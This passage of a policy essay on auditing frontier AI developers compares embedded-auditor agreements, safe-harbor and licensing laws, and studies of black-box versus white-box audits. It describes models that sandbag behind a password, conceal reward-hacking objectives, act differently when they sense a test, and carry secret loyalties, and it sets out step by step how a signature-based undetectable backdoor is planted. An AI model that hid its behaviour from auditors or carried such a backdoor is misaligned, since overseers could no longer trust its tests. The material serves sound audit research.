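| Apollo Research | Four months, team of six | Whether models could secretly work against their developers; selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | People OpenAI selects; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
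| METR | No end date reported; the first phase covers one training run | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward); saved versions of the model, training and test records, monitoring records | Part of an "agreed access" that OpenAI did not define | OpenAI's general rule, which allows publication after it redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests; selected models, results and safety documents | Researchers OpenAI approves in advance | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
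| Goodfire | No end date reported | The internals of models during training, studied with Goodfire's own software | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Some findings, as the work proceeds |

These agreements give auditors access to material that no customer could see. For example, Apollo will examine the claim that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use, and it needs OpenAI's records to do so.

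However, Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that the company had skipped a safety test, Apollo would need a record of this or OpenAI's confirmation to publish it. Apollo may tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The rule helps keep gossip and misunderstandings out of the published findings, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the evidence that interviews are supposed to add.

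Critics say this falls well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had pledged. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the auditors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Those messages can show an auditor what worried staff before anyone prepared an answer for outsiders. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments. If he is right, the agreements fail to serve one of the main purposes of embedding auditors.

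OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded audits and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says auditors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is opening some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also acknowledges that METR's first project is narrower than METR proposed.

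There are no standards, as Anthropic also says. But Anthropic faced the same problem a month earlier and still agreed to broader terms with METR, so the lack of standards can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI's promise of deeper access deserves some patience, since these are first agreements. It will be easy to check whether OpenAI has kept that promise when the Transluce project is due for its second stage.

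The announcement came soon after a dispute about contact with outsiders. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. The three say they feared the company was retreating from its pledge.

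One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he saw auditors haggling over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly. Another, Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise". These accounts don't settle whether the dismissals were justified. Either way, other employees may now be more cautious with auditors, and an auditor who relies on interviews would then learn less.

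### Too few auditors, too many ties

Vetting can replace technical limits only if enough people can pass it. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field has only a few dozen organizations worldwide. A single organization, METR, investigated the Hugging Face attack, tested the monitoring systems of both Anthropic and OpenAI, reviews Anthropic's risk reports, and now has agreements to work inside both companies. If METR tends to overlook a type of problem, that problem may also go unnoticed in audits across the rest of the industry.

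Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He points out that large banks have whole teams of examiners, and that six people with an employee's access also receive as many documents as an employee does. They will spend most of their time keeping up and will miss things. He concludes that the arrangement is only a pilot, which seems fair.

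Auditors also get little time. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had promised it five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release but gave it four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for auditors, says that at least 20 business days are often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, says outside auditors often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

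More money will help auditors, but not quickly. METR secured commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026 and can use the money to hire, but many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that experts will probably have crossed paths during their careers. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some employees of AI companies, and that some people on one of its audits had close personal relationships with employees of those companies.

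Free use of the companies' models also ties auditors to them. METR used about $400,000 in API credits on the Hugging Face investigation alone, and it needs the models for its research. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. He thinks Goodfire's agreement looks much like contract work for OpenAI. Such work may produce useful research, but the public shouldn't trust it as much as an independent audit.

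Brundage and colleagues propose several remedies. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between a developer and an auditing job, in either direction. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees accounting firms, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. These measures are sensible, but a waiting period would shrink an already small pool of experts, at least at first.

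Deep access also means that more people know a company's secrets and more computers store them. AI companies fear that embedded auditors could take proprietary information to rivals. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key to public models and later probed METR's infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Supporters of restricted interfaces have the better argument on this point.

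### Access by invitation

All these arrangements depend on the developer's consent. OpenAI chose the questions in the Hugging Face investigation, and Anthropic set the tiers that determine who may publish freely. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

An auditor can refuse poor terms, but the company may then find a less demanding auditor or skip the audit. If the auditor accepts the terms, it learns something useful, but the company can say that outsiders have examined its work. Vetting doesn't solve this problem, because it establishes whether the company can trust the auditor and gives the auditor no power over the company. Kokotajlo wants the law to require outside audits and specify how extensive they must be.

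## The case for letting the law decide who may test

A developer can refuse to run an auditor's program on a secure server as easily as it can refuse to let the auditor into the building. Better software and better auditors don't change this. People who take the third position therefore want the law to decide who may test a model.

Those who want the law to decide who may test propose two remedies. Some would protect anyone who tests an AI product in good faith, so that testers need no approval. This would open testing to nearly everyone, but only for products already on sale. Others want governments to license auditors or give chosen auditors a right of access. That could extend testing to unreleased models, but someone would have to choose the auditors.

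### Testing without permission

Large AI companies' terms of service forbid much of what a safety tester does, such as coaxing a chatbot into hate speech or past its safeguards. According to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), a company can respond by closing the tester's account without warning or explanation, which takes away a tool the tester may need for other work.

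Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account of the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, who helped show that the image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Such suspensions soon cost a tester hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and blocks on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to start again. Longpre and colleagues also know of suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection, but give few details, to keep the researchers anonymous. They acknowledge that their evidence comes from informal conversations among people who chose to do this work, so it leaves out anyone who was frightened off. It is enough to show that the problem existed in early 2024, but not how common it was.

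Testers also fear lawsuits. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorization, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue someone who gets around a technical lock on copyrighted material. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's testing of its model amounted to hacking.

Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two promises. The first is a legal safe harbor, a commitment not to sue good-faith researchers who follow published rules for disclosing flaws. Under such rules, a tester promptly reports a flaw to the company and keeps the details private for an agreed time, usually 90 days. The tester must not harm users or disrupt the service, and a tester who comes across other people's data must stop and report it. Without common rules, some researchers tell only close contacts about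 a dangerous flaw, and the public learns of it late.

The company must not be the only judge of whether a tester acted in good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic offered safe harbors for security research, but reserved "final and sole discretion" over who qualified. Longpre and colleagues propose that testers justify their conduct in court if necessary. Nobody would need to vet them beforehand, because the protection would depend on what they did.

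Their second request is a technical safe harbor, a promise not to suspend researchers' accounts. This is harder to arrange, because a tester and a criminal may send the same request for bomb-making instructions. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits could approve researchers, give them access through traceable keys, and answer for any misuse. Researchers would still be vetted, but not by the company. Alternatively, the company could suspend accounts first and offer a transparent appeal, which avoids vetting but interrupts the research.

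The main objection is that criminals would pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that a criminal who broke the rules would get no protection, so misuse would be no easier than before. This is convincing for protection from lawsuits, because a court can examine the tester's conduct later. It is less convincing for protection from account closure, because someone who has extracted dangerous instructions still has them after the account is closed.

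A safe harbor also doesn't give outsiders access to unreleased models. It removes the penalties for using access that a person already has, but doesn't require a company to grant any. The public had no accounts for the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so a promise not to close accounts wouldn't have helped anyone examine it. Even with a released product, an outside tester often can't tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it.

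These promises were also voluntary. OpenAI widened its safe harbor to cover some model safety research after reading a draft of the proposal, but a company can later narrow such a promise. A statute would be more dependable, and only governments can protect testers from criminal charges. The US Justice Department took a step in that direction in 2022, when it announced that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers.

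### Who chooses the auditor

To give outside auditors access to an unreleased model, the law has to require its developer to grant it. The most detailed American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill introduced in July that Congress has not passed. The table compares it with other laws, bills and voluntary commitments.

| Rule | Who selects the auditor | Access promised | Technical interface |
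|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (voluntary) | The developer | "Appropriate" access to the model, information and time | An API is one option for testing after release |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The European Commission, which may appoint outside experts | The model, including source code | APIs or other technical means |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Researchers apply to a national regulator | Platform data needed to study certain risks to the public | Interfaces specified in the regulator's request, such as databases or APIs |
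| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | The developer | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | None in lawyers' summaries, which mention security protocols |
| California SB 813 (2025 text) | The developer, from private bodies approved by the state | No general right; certification is voluntary | None |
| California AB 1405 (2025 text) | Whoever commissions the audit, from auditors enrolled with the state | None | None |
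| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | The developer; the very largest must use a licensed auditor | Records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit | None |
| White House accord (September 2026, voluntary) | The company | No enforceable right | None reported |

In most rows the developer still makes the choice, even where the law requires an audit. The main exceptions are European.

### What "appropriate" means in Europe

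The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A developer can sign the Code of Practice to show how it will do this, or show it in some other way. The Code says that "appropriate" access may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative", but it does not spell out what an auditor should receive. Charnock and colleagues fill the gap with three access levels:

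- AL1, which they match with best practice, is black-box access in their broad sense. The auditor can read the raw chain of thought, switch off filters, and test versions saved during training or built without refusals. The developer also supplies the system prompt (its standing instructions to the model), a list of safeguards and limited facts about the training data. The auditor has at least 20 business days.
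- AL2, matched with the state of the art, adds word probabilities and the filters' verdicts. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it further, on data of the auditor's choice, and receives a detailed account of how the developer ran its own tests.
- AL3, matched with more innovative methods, adds activations, gradients and more freedom in fine-tuning. The auditor sees a detailed breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports, and has more than 20 business days.

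They suggest AL1 for a minor update, AL2 for a big jump in ability, and AL3 when the release decision depends on the result or when privacy tools can make white-box access safe. They judge AL2 "clearly within reach" today because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks, and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably deal with any that remain. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside auditor that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

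Even AL1 is more than many auditors get, since some have had a week or less. But if a duty is tied to "best practice", the standard will stay low when all companies offer little, because best practice means what they generally accept. A fixed number like 20 business days avoids this problem. Charnock and colleagues also warn that the Code is open to interpretation, and that following best practice may not be enough to comply with it.

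The Code also includes a limited safe harbor. For testing after release, signatories must publish criteria for choosing outside evaluators and must not retaliate, legally or technically, against those evaluators if they follow certain rules when testing and publishing. This resembles what Longpre and colleagues wanted, but it protects only evaluators the company has accepted.

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission decide who tests a model, instead of leaving that choice to the developer. The Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can fine a developer that refuses access. It can order an evaluation when the documents it has requested don't settle whether the developer is complying, or when it needs to investigate a serious risk across the EU. Because this power is for investigating particular cases, it can't replace regular audits.

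Article 40 of the Digital Services Act sets out a more routine procedure, though it covers very large online platforms and search engines, not AI models as such. Researchers apply to a national regulator and must show that they are affiliated with a research organization, independent of commercial interests and able to keep data secure. They must also disclose their funding and explain why they need the data. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a request that specifies the interface. The platform can object that the request endangers security or trade secrets, but it must propose another way to provide the data, and the regulator decides.

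This procedure comes closest to the modest proposal at the end of the case for interfaces, in which someone other than the company approves a question and software then makes it safer to answer. It also shows that a law can require an interface and still vet the people who use it.

### Licensed auditors in the United States

Illinois has the only AI law in the United States that requires outside audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that from 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the findings. The auditor must also have experience with experts in frontier model safety, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level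 Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

These rules prevent the worst conflicts of interest, but a company can still choose an auditor known for leniency. DLA Piper adds that no state body has an explicit right to see an unredacted report. Illinois officials might therefore struggle to find out whether a developer had redacted too much.

The FRONTIER Act has similar rules for large developers, meaning those that have taken in over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. Very large developers, for which the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion, would also have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security.

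Under the bill, an ordinary auditor checks whether a company has followed its own safety plan, while a licensed auditor must also judge whether the plan is good enough. If a company promised to run three tests before release and ran them, it would probably pass the ordinary audit. A licensed auditor could still report that the three tests would miss a dangerous ability, and recommend a fourth.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far because it avoids writing detailed technical standards into law. Licensed auditors could change their methods as models change. Andrew Freedman of Fathom similarly argues for a competitive market of auditors "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Their argument is strong because Congress can't foresee every test an auditor will need. It is also a reason not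 to name a particular interface in the statute.

The bill would correct several faults of today's voluntary audits. At least every six months, the auditor would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit it first. The report would have to describe any important limit on the auditor's access. A developer that refused access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, and a court could order it to comply.

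But the very large developers would still choose and pay their auditors. Few companies would meet the thresholds, so an auditor that displeased one client could lose a large part of its income. Auditors might then compete on leniency as well as skill. The main check is the threat of losing their licence, which gives them a good reason to report faults. An auditor can lose its licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it.

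Freedman's word "accountable" needs qualifying, however, because the U.S. House of Representatives bill would shield licensed auditors from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. A victim could sue only over death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The threat of losing a licence would therefore have to deter most of the poor work that lawsuits deter in other professions.

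Licensing also gives one official great influence over who can audit. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, who would judge both an applicant's independence and its proposed methods. Expert panels would advise, but the Under Secretary would decide. An administration friendly to the industry could license weak auditors, and a hostile one could exclude competent auditors it disliked. This risk is the most serious objection to public accreditation, because moving the choice of auditor from the company to the state helps only if the state chooses well.

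A shortage of auditors could also delay the scheme. The duty to hire a licensed auditor would begin at least a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one that could take on a client. If nobody qualified, the duty would never begin. Strict independence rules are sensible, but they make that outcome more likely in a field with only a few dozen organizations.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, is reworking it and may proceed without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte. The new version would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. The original would have barred states from imposing their own new obligations on third-party audits, but stricter state laws would survive under Trahan's November 19 outline, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group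 CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of that month.

California's two bills rely on accreditation and don't create a general right of access. The 2025 text of SB 813 would let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers. Certified developers would gain a defence against some lawsuits, but a developer that didn't want the defence could decline certification. AB 1405 would make auditors enrol with a state agency and let people report their misconduct. This could expose bad auditors, but it wouldn't help auditors gain access to a company that refused them.

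The White House accord, which six technology companies signed in September, is weaker still, because an auditor the companies turn away can't use it to gain access to the models.

### Vetting on the public's behalf

Every mandatory scheme except legal protection for good-faith testers relies on someone vetting the auditor. That protection can do without vetting because it covers products already in public use. When the law extends to confidential records or unreleased models, lawmakers want to know who the auditor is.

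Legal vetting of auditors mostly covers different things than a developer's vetting would. A developer wants to know whether an auditor will keep its secrets. The independence rules in Illinois and in the FRONTIER Act exist so that the public can trust what the auditor reports about the company. An interface that hides a model's weights reduces the worry about secrets but not the worry about trust, since an auditor that depends on the developer's money can run easy tests even through a perfectly secure interface.

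American lawmakers expect to protect secrets mainly by controlling people. In the FRONTIER Act's compliance audits, a developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and require the auditor to read material on its premises. A developer might argue that a restricted interface is another security measure of this kind. For licensed auditors, the measures would have to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protecting confidential business information. An auditor could object that an interface blocked a test it needed, and the outcome would depend on whether that test was "reasonably necessary". An official or judge deciding this would need to know what the auditor could have learned from the queries the interface allowed.

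## What queries alone can reveal

In 2024 Casper and colleagues made the first full case that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Their central argument is that an auditor can prove a model is capable of giving harmful answers by finding one, but can't prove it is incapable by collecting harmless ones, even a million of them. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone could send, and without further assumptions, testing some of them guarantees nothing about the rest.

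An auditor who can only query a model has to guess which inputs matter, and the result depends on those guesses. Asking the model to explain itself helps little. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that the reasons a language model gives for a decision tend not to match how it reached the decision.

A white-box auditor can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, including gibberish-looking strings that a person would be very unlikely to type. However, Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones, and that people wrote or guided some of the most effective ones. An auditor without access to a model's internals can also search for weaknesses in an open model and try the results on the closed one. Some of the strongest attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from this method.

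By contrast, Google claimed in 2021, while lobbying the European Union over the draft AI Act, that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but in their paper they argue mostly from principle and from other people's experiments, and don't measure how much an auditor loses by seeing only outputs.

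### Trading access against queries

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated auditors with different amounts of three resources: access to the model's internals, queries, and computing power. In each simulation, a small neural network called a probe learned the audit task from examples with known answers, then performed it on new cases. A larger probe represented an auditor with more computing power. The researchers ran each combination 64 times, and their main charts show the best run on the test data, so those scores are somewhat inflated.

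One task was to measure unfair treatment by a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. A lender's classifier might approve 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another, a gap of 15 percentage points. If *f*(*x*) is the prediction for applicant *x*, *a* is the applicant's group and E means the average, the gap is:

Δ = | E[*f*(*x*) | *a* = 1] − E[*f*(*x*) | *a* = 0] |

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes. For all but the smaller probes, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10, where the largest possible gap is 1. Adding access to internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large probe, estimates from predictions alone were already quite accurate.

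This makes sense, because the gap is measured from the model's outputs, and the main difficulty is sampling error. Suppose a lender approves about half the applicants in each group. If an auditor simply compares 50 answers from each group, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. With 5,000 answers from each, the standard error falls to 1 point. A tight query limit therefore hinders this kind of audit more than a refusal to show activations does.

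The results were very different when the developer might be cheating. Suppose an auditor submits a loan application and the developer returns the model's answer to a different application. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 classifiers. They chose substitutes that reversed the model's decision but otherwise resembled the originals and left the model about equally confident.

They scored the probes by AUROC, a standard measure of how well a detector separates two kinds of case. Here, it is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen falsified answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.50.

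Probes given only the model's predictions scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries. The prediction "approved" is the same whichever application it belongs to. On average, giving probes the model's raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, probably because it still contained details of the application that later layers had lost.

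These gains bring the average to only about 0.69, which is better than guessing but not good enough to accuse a company of fraud. The simulation also assumes that a developer who swaps the application passes on the substitute's real activations. A determined cheat might fake those too, although Goyal and colleagues argue that activations from several layers are harder to fake than one answer.

### Detecting lies

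For their last task, Goyal and colleagues used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked each model whether a statement was true, and separate instructions told the model either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave the wrong answer about a statement it otherwise got right. The researchers gave the probes the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

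Access to one hidden layer helped the probes more than thousands of extra queries did. With the layer nearest the output and just 100 transcripts, they scored 0.92, compared with 0.90 for 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With both that layer and 3,000 transcripts, they scored 0.98. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less on average.

The probes received only the layer's average over the reply, compressed to 256 numbers. An audit interface could return a summary of that size if the developer was satisfied that it revealed nothing important about the model. But one access rule might not suit every model. Probes given only the reply text scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on a model from the French company Mistral. Probes on the Mistral model also kept improving with deeper layers.

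The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on. In one new setting, a model denied knowing something because the user had stated a harmful purpose. In another, it changed its answer under that sort of pressure. With the most data and full access to the hidden layers, the probes averaged 0.99 on familiar lies but only 0.67 on new ones. On answers changed under pressure, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing.

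More access sometimes made these results worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes partly learned to recognize the instruction to deceive, which is absent when a model lies for some other reason. An auditor would most want to catch lies that nobody requested, so 0.67 is a better guide to such a probe's practical performance than 0.99.

The study has other limits. Its classifiers took only five inputs and were tiny compared with a frontier model. The language models were larger, but they were open, and the researchers knew which replies were lies. An auditor facing a new frontier model would have few examples of known lies. The probes also used fixed sets of queries, whereas a human auditor can choose each question based on earlier answers. The study could therefore underestimate what a skilled person can learn from queries alone.

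### Games with a planted secret

Auditing games allow for that skill. One team trains a model with a secret, and other people try to discover it.

In 2025 Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the process that rewarded it, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. Goyal and colleagues add that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to an API did not.

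The result favours deep access, but only one team worked without it. The teams with deep access had both the weights and the training data, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered. If the training data revealed the objective, an auditor might have found it by reading documents, without looking inside the model.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a harder game, in which auditors looked for models that were sandbagging, or hiding what they could do. Two of the five models did badly on some tests unless the input contained a secret password. The other three were honest, but two of them had odd habits, such as using double negatives, that might mislead an auditor.

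One sandbagger, called Cedar, imitated a much smaller model. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, Cedar gave the correct answer, 11, if it had the password. Without the password, it made a mistake and answered eight. The smaller model answered six. Because Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a weaker but honest model, its answers gave the auditors little reason to suspect it.

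The auditors first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and running a simple lie detector on the activations. They classified one of the five models correctly, and named Cedar as the only one fit for release. They had activations as well, so this was not a pure test of black-box access. Relying on the lie detector would have improved their predictions somewhat, but they didn't trust it enough.

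The auditors then received another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models. They caught Cedar, because training it on a single correct answer sharply improved its scores. They still got only two of the five right. Honest models sometimes improved with training too, and the auditors ran out of time to train every model on every test.

Fine-tuning was better at removing sandbagging than at proving it. Removing it may be enough for an auditor who only wants to know the most a model can do. A developer can also offer fine-tuning through an API, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5. But the evidence is limited to one team of auditors and to models deliberately trained to underperform. A model that learned to sandbag on its own might be easier or harder to catch.

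*AuditBench* gives the best evidence in favour of queries. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model repeatedly with different tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. With its best tool, which worked without access to the model's internals, it succeeded in 58.0%. The tool had another AI system write many varied opening texts, which the model under audit continued without the usual chat format. White-box tools helped on some of the easier models, but on the models trained most strongly not to confess, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat.

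For example, one kind of model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. Chatting with the model rarely uncovered this, and none of the white-box tools helped. The agent then used a tool that made the model write the user's messages instead of its own replies. The model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the agent the clue it needed. The agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

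An ordinary chat window doesn't allow such tricks, but a developer could build an interface that does without revealing any activations. This would be an easy way to improve black-box audits, and it could help more than giving auditors internals they can't interpret.

But the white-box tools may have scored low partly because the agent using them was a poor investigator. In one case, the model's secret was that it faked solutions to programming tests. A tool pointed to features connected with the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the secret. A human expert might have understood the clue. Even with the best tools, the agent usually failed on the models that were hardest to audit.

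Queries work less well when the behaviour is narrow. The models in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) secretly favoured one particular person or group. Five black-box techniques detected this only when the auditor knew whom the model served; knowing the conditions that triggered the behaviour was not enough. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for can therefore send many sensible queries and find nothing. These were small open models with planted loyalties, so the result doesn't show how common such behaviour is. Rare failures are a separate difficulty because finding them can take many queries, which matters most when a developer caps the number.

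### When the model recognizes the test

An early argument for black-box audits, made in 2024, was that they show how a system behaves in practice. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* even described their results as guaranteed to be faithful to that behaviour. This claim assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, puts this in doubt. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), it first attracted notice when Claude 3 Opus, asked to find an odd sentence in a long text, speculated that someone had put it there as a joke or a test. Researchers later asked nine frontier models to distinguish tests from ordinary use in 1,000 transcripts. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts in which the model was acting as an agent.

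A model's ability to recognize a test matters to an auditor only if the model then behaves differently. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the research institute AVERI, gives evidence that this can happen. In a project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the reasoning of the company's o3 model. Removing o3's remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. An auditor who only watched o3 in a test could have judged it safer than it was.

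Reading a model's chain of thought reveals a suspicion of being tested only if the model writes it down. When Anthropic examined the activations of its model Mythos Preview, it found signs of unwritten awareness of being tested in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned a test in only 0.8%. Anthropic also used a technique called steering to suppress the activity associated with this awareness, and saw some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour.

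Apollo therefore argues that auditors need access to a model's activations and raw chain of thought, the ability to fine-tune it, and versions with weaker safeguards. If a company uses steering in its own tests, its outside auditors should be able to use it too. Otherwise the company could make its model behave as though it were not being tested, while the auditors had to test a model that might be behaving better because it detected the test.

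Apollo would gain from demand for deeper audits, but others share its worry. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator refused to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

Apollo goes too far when it says auditors must assume that evaluation awareness is always present and always materially affects black-box results. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which compliance changed noticeably in only five of 25 models when they thought they were being observed, and another which found that awareness expressed in words had limited effect on behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns against treating awareness as a single trait.

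Still, an auditor can't know in advance whether a new model will behave differently when it believes it is being tested. The direct way to find out is to alter that belief and see whether the behavior changes, which ordinary queries don't allow. Apollo's case for more than black-box access is therefore sound, even if test awareness turns out to be harmless in most models.

The experiment with o3 required someone to edit the model's written reasoning, but a developer could still offer that function through a restricted interface such as an API. Apollo itself asks for "steerable endpoints", which would let auditors query a model while steering reduces its suspicion. The auditors would have to trust that the developer's steering removed the suspicion and nothing else. Tools for running white-box tests without handing over the weights could reduce that need for trust.

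### A backdoor that no query can find

Someone who controls a model's training could also hide a behaviour deliberately. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that queries can't be relied on to find it. In the paper's example, a bank pays a dishonest firm to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The firm adds a backdoor that lets it turn any refusal into an approval by changing a few insignificant digits in the application. It can then sell this service to people the bank would have refused.

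The method uses a digital signature. Whoever holds a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one. The backdoor works as follows:

1. The altered classifier treats part of each application as a message and some of the remaining digits as a possible signature.
2. It checks the signature with the public key while the original classifier assesses the application.
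3. If the signature is invalid, it returns the original classifier's answer. If the signature is valid, it returns whatever answer the firm wants.

An ordinary application will almost never contain a valid signature. If only one of 2<sup>128</sup> possible signatures is valid for a given application, an auditor sending a billion queries a second would need about 10<sup>22</sup> years to try them all. A cleverer search wouldn't help, because an efficient way to find a valid signature would break the signature scheme.

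The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they do, but much of modern cryptography depends on them. If they exist, then for every procedure for training a classifier there is a backdoor that no efficient program can detect by querying. An efficient program is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. An auditor who has seen examples of altered applications still can't use them to make new ones.

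White-box access gives the auditor only limited help. An auditor reading the classifier's code might notice the signature checker, since the basic design doesn't hide it, but still couldn't find an application that set it off. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove, under other standard assumptions, that for some simple networks with one hidden layer, the firm can hide a backdoor even from an auditor who has all the weights and the training data. To do this, the firm only has to tamper with the random numbers used in training.

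To rule this out, an auditor would need evidence of how the firm trained the model and where its random numbers came from. Another defence is to add random noise to each input, so that the few altered digits lose their effect. This works only if the noise is large compared with the alteration, but too much noise makes the classifier less accurate.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a malicious trainer can build some backdoors in classifiers that nobody can feasibly detect. This is a narrower claim than their summary, which calls detecting backdoors in classifiers "impossible". The theorem doesn't show that ordinary training produces such backdoors, and it doesn't cover language models that write long answers. Flattery, for example, isn't hidden behind a secret key, so an auditor may notice it in the first few conversations. A clean black-box audit therefore doesn't rule out sabotage, but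 the theorem gives little reason to think that such audits miss most faults.

### Matching access to the question

The table shows the least access that offers a reasonable chance of an answer. It draws on the experiments above and the techniques listed in Casper et al. and Charnock et al.

| Audit question | Access needed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Does a classifier treat two groups differently on average? | Black-box | Too few queries make the estimate imprecise |
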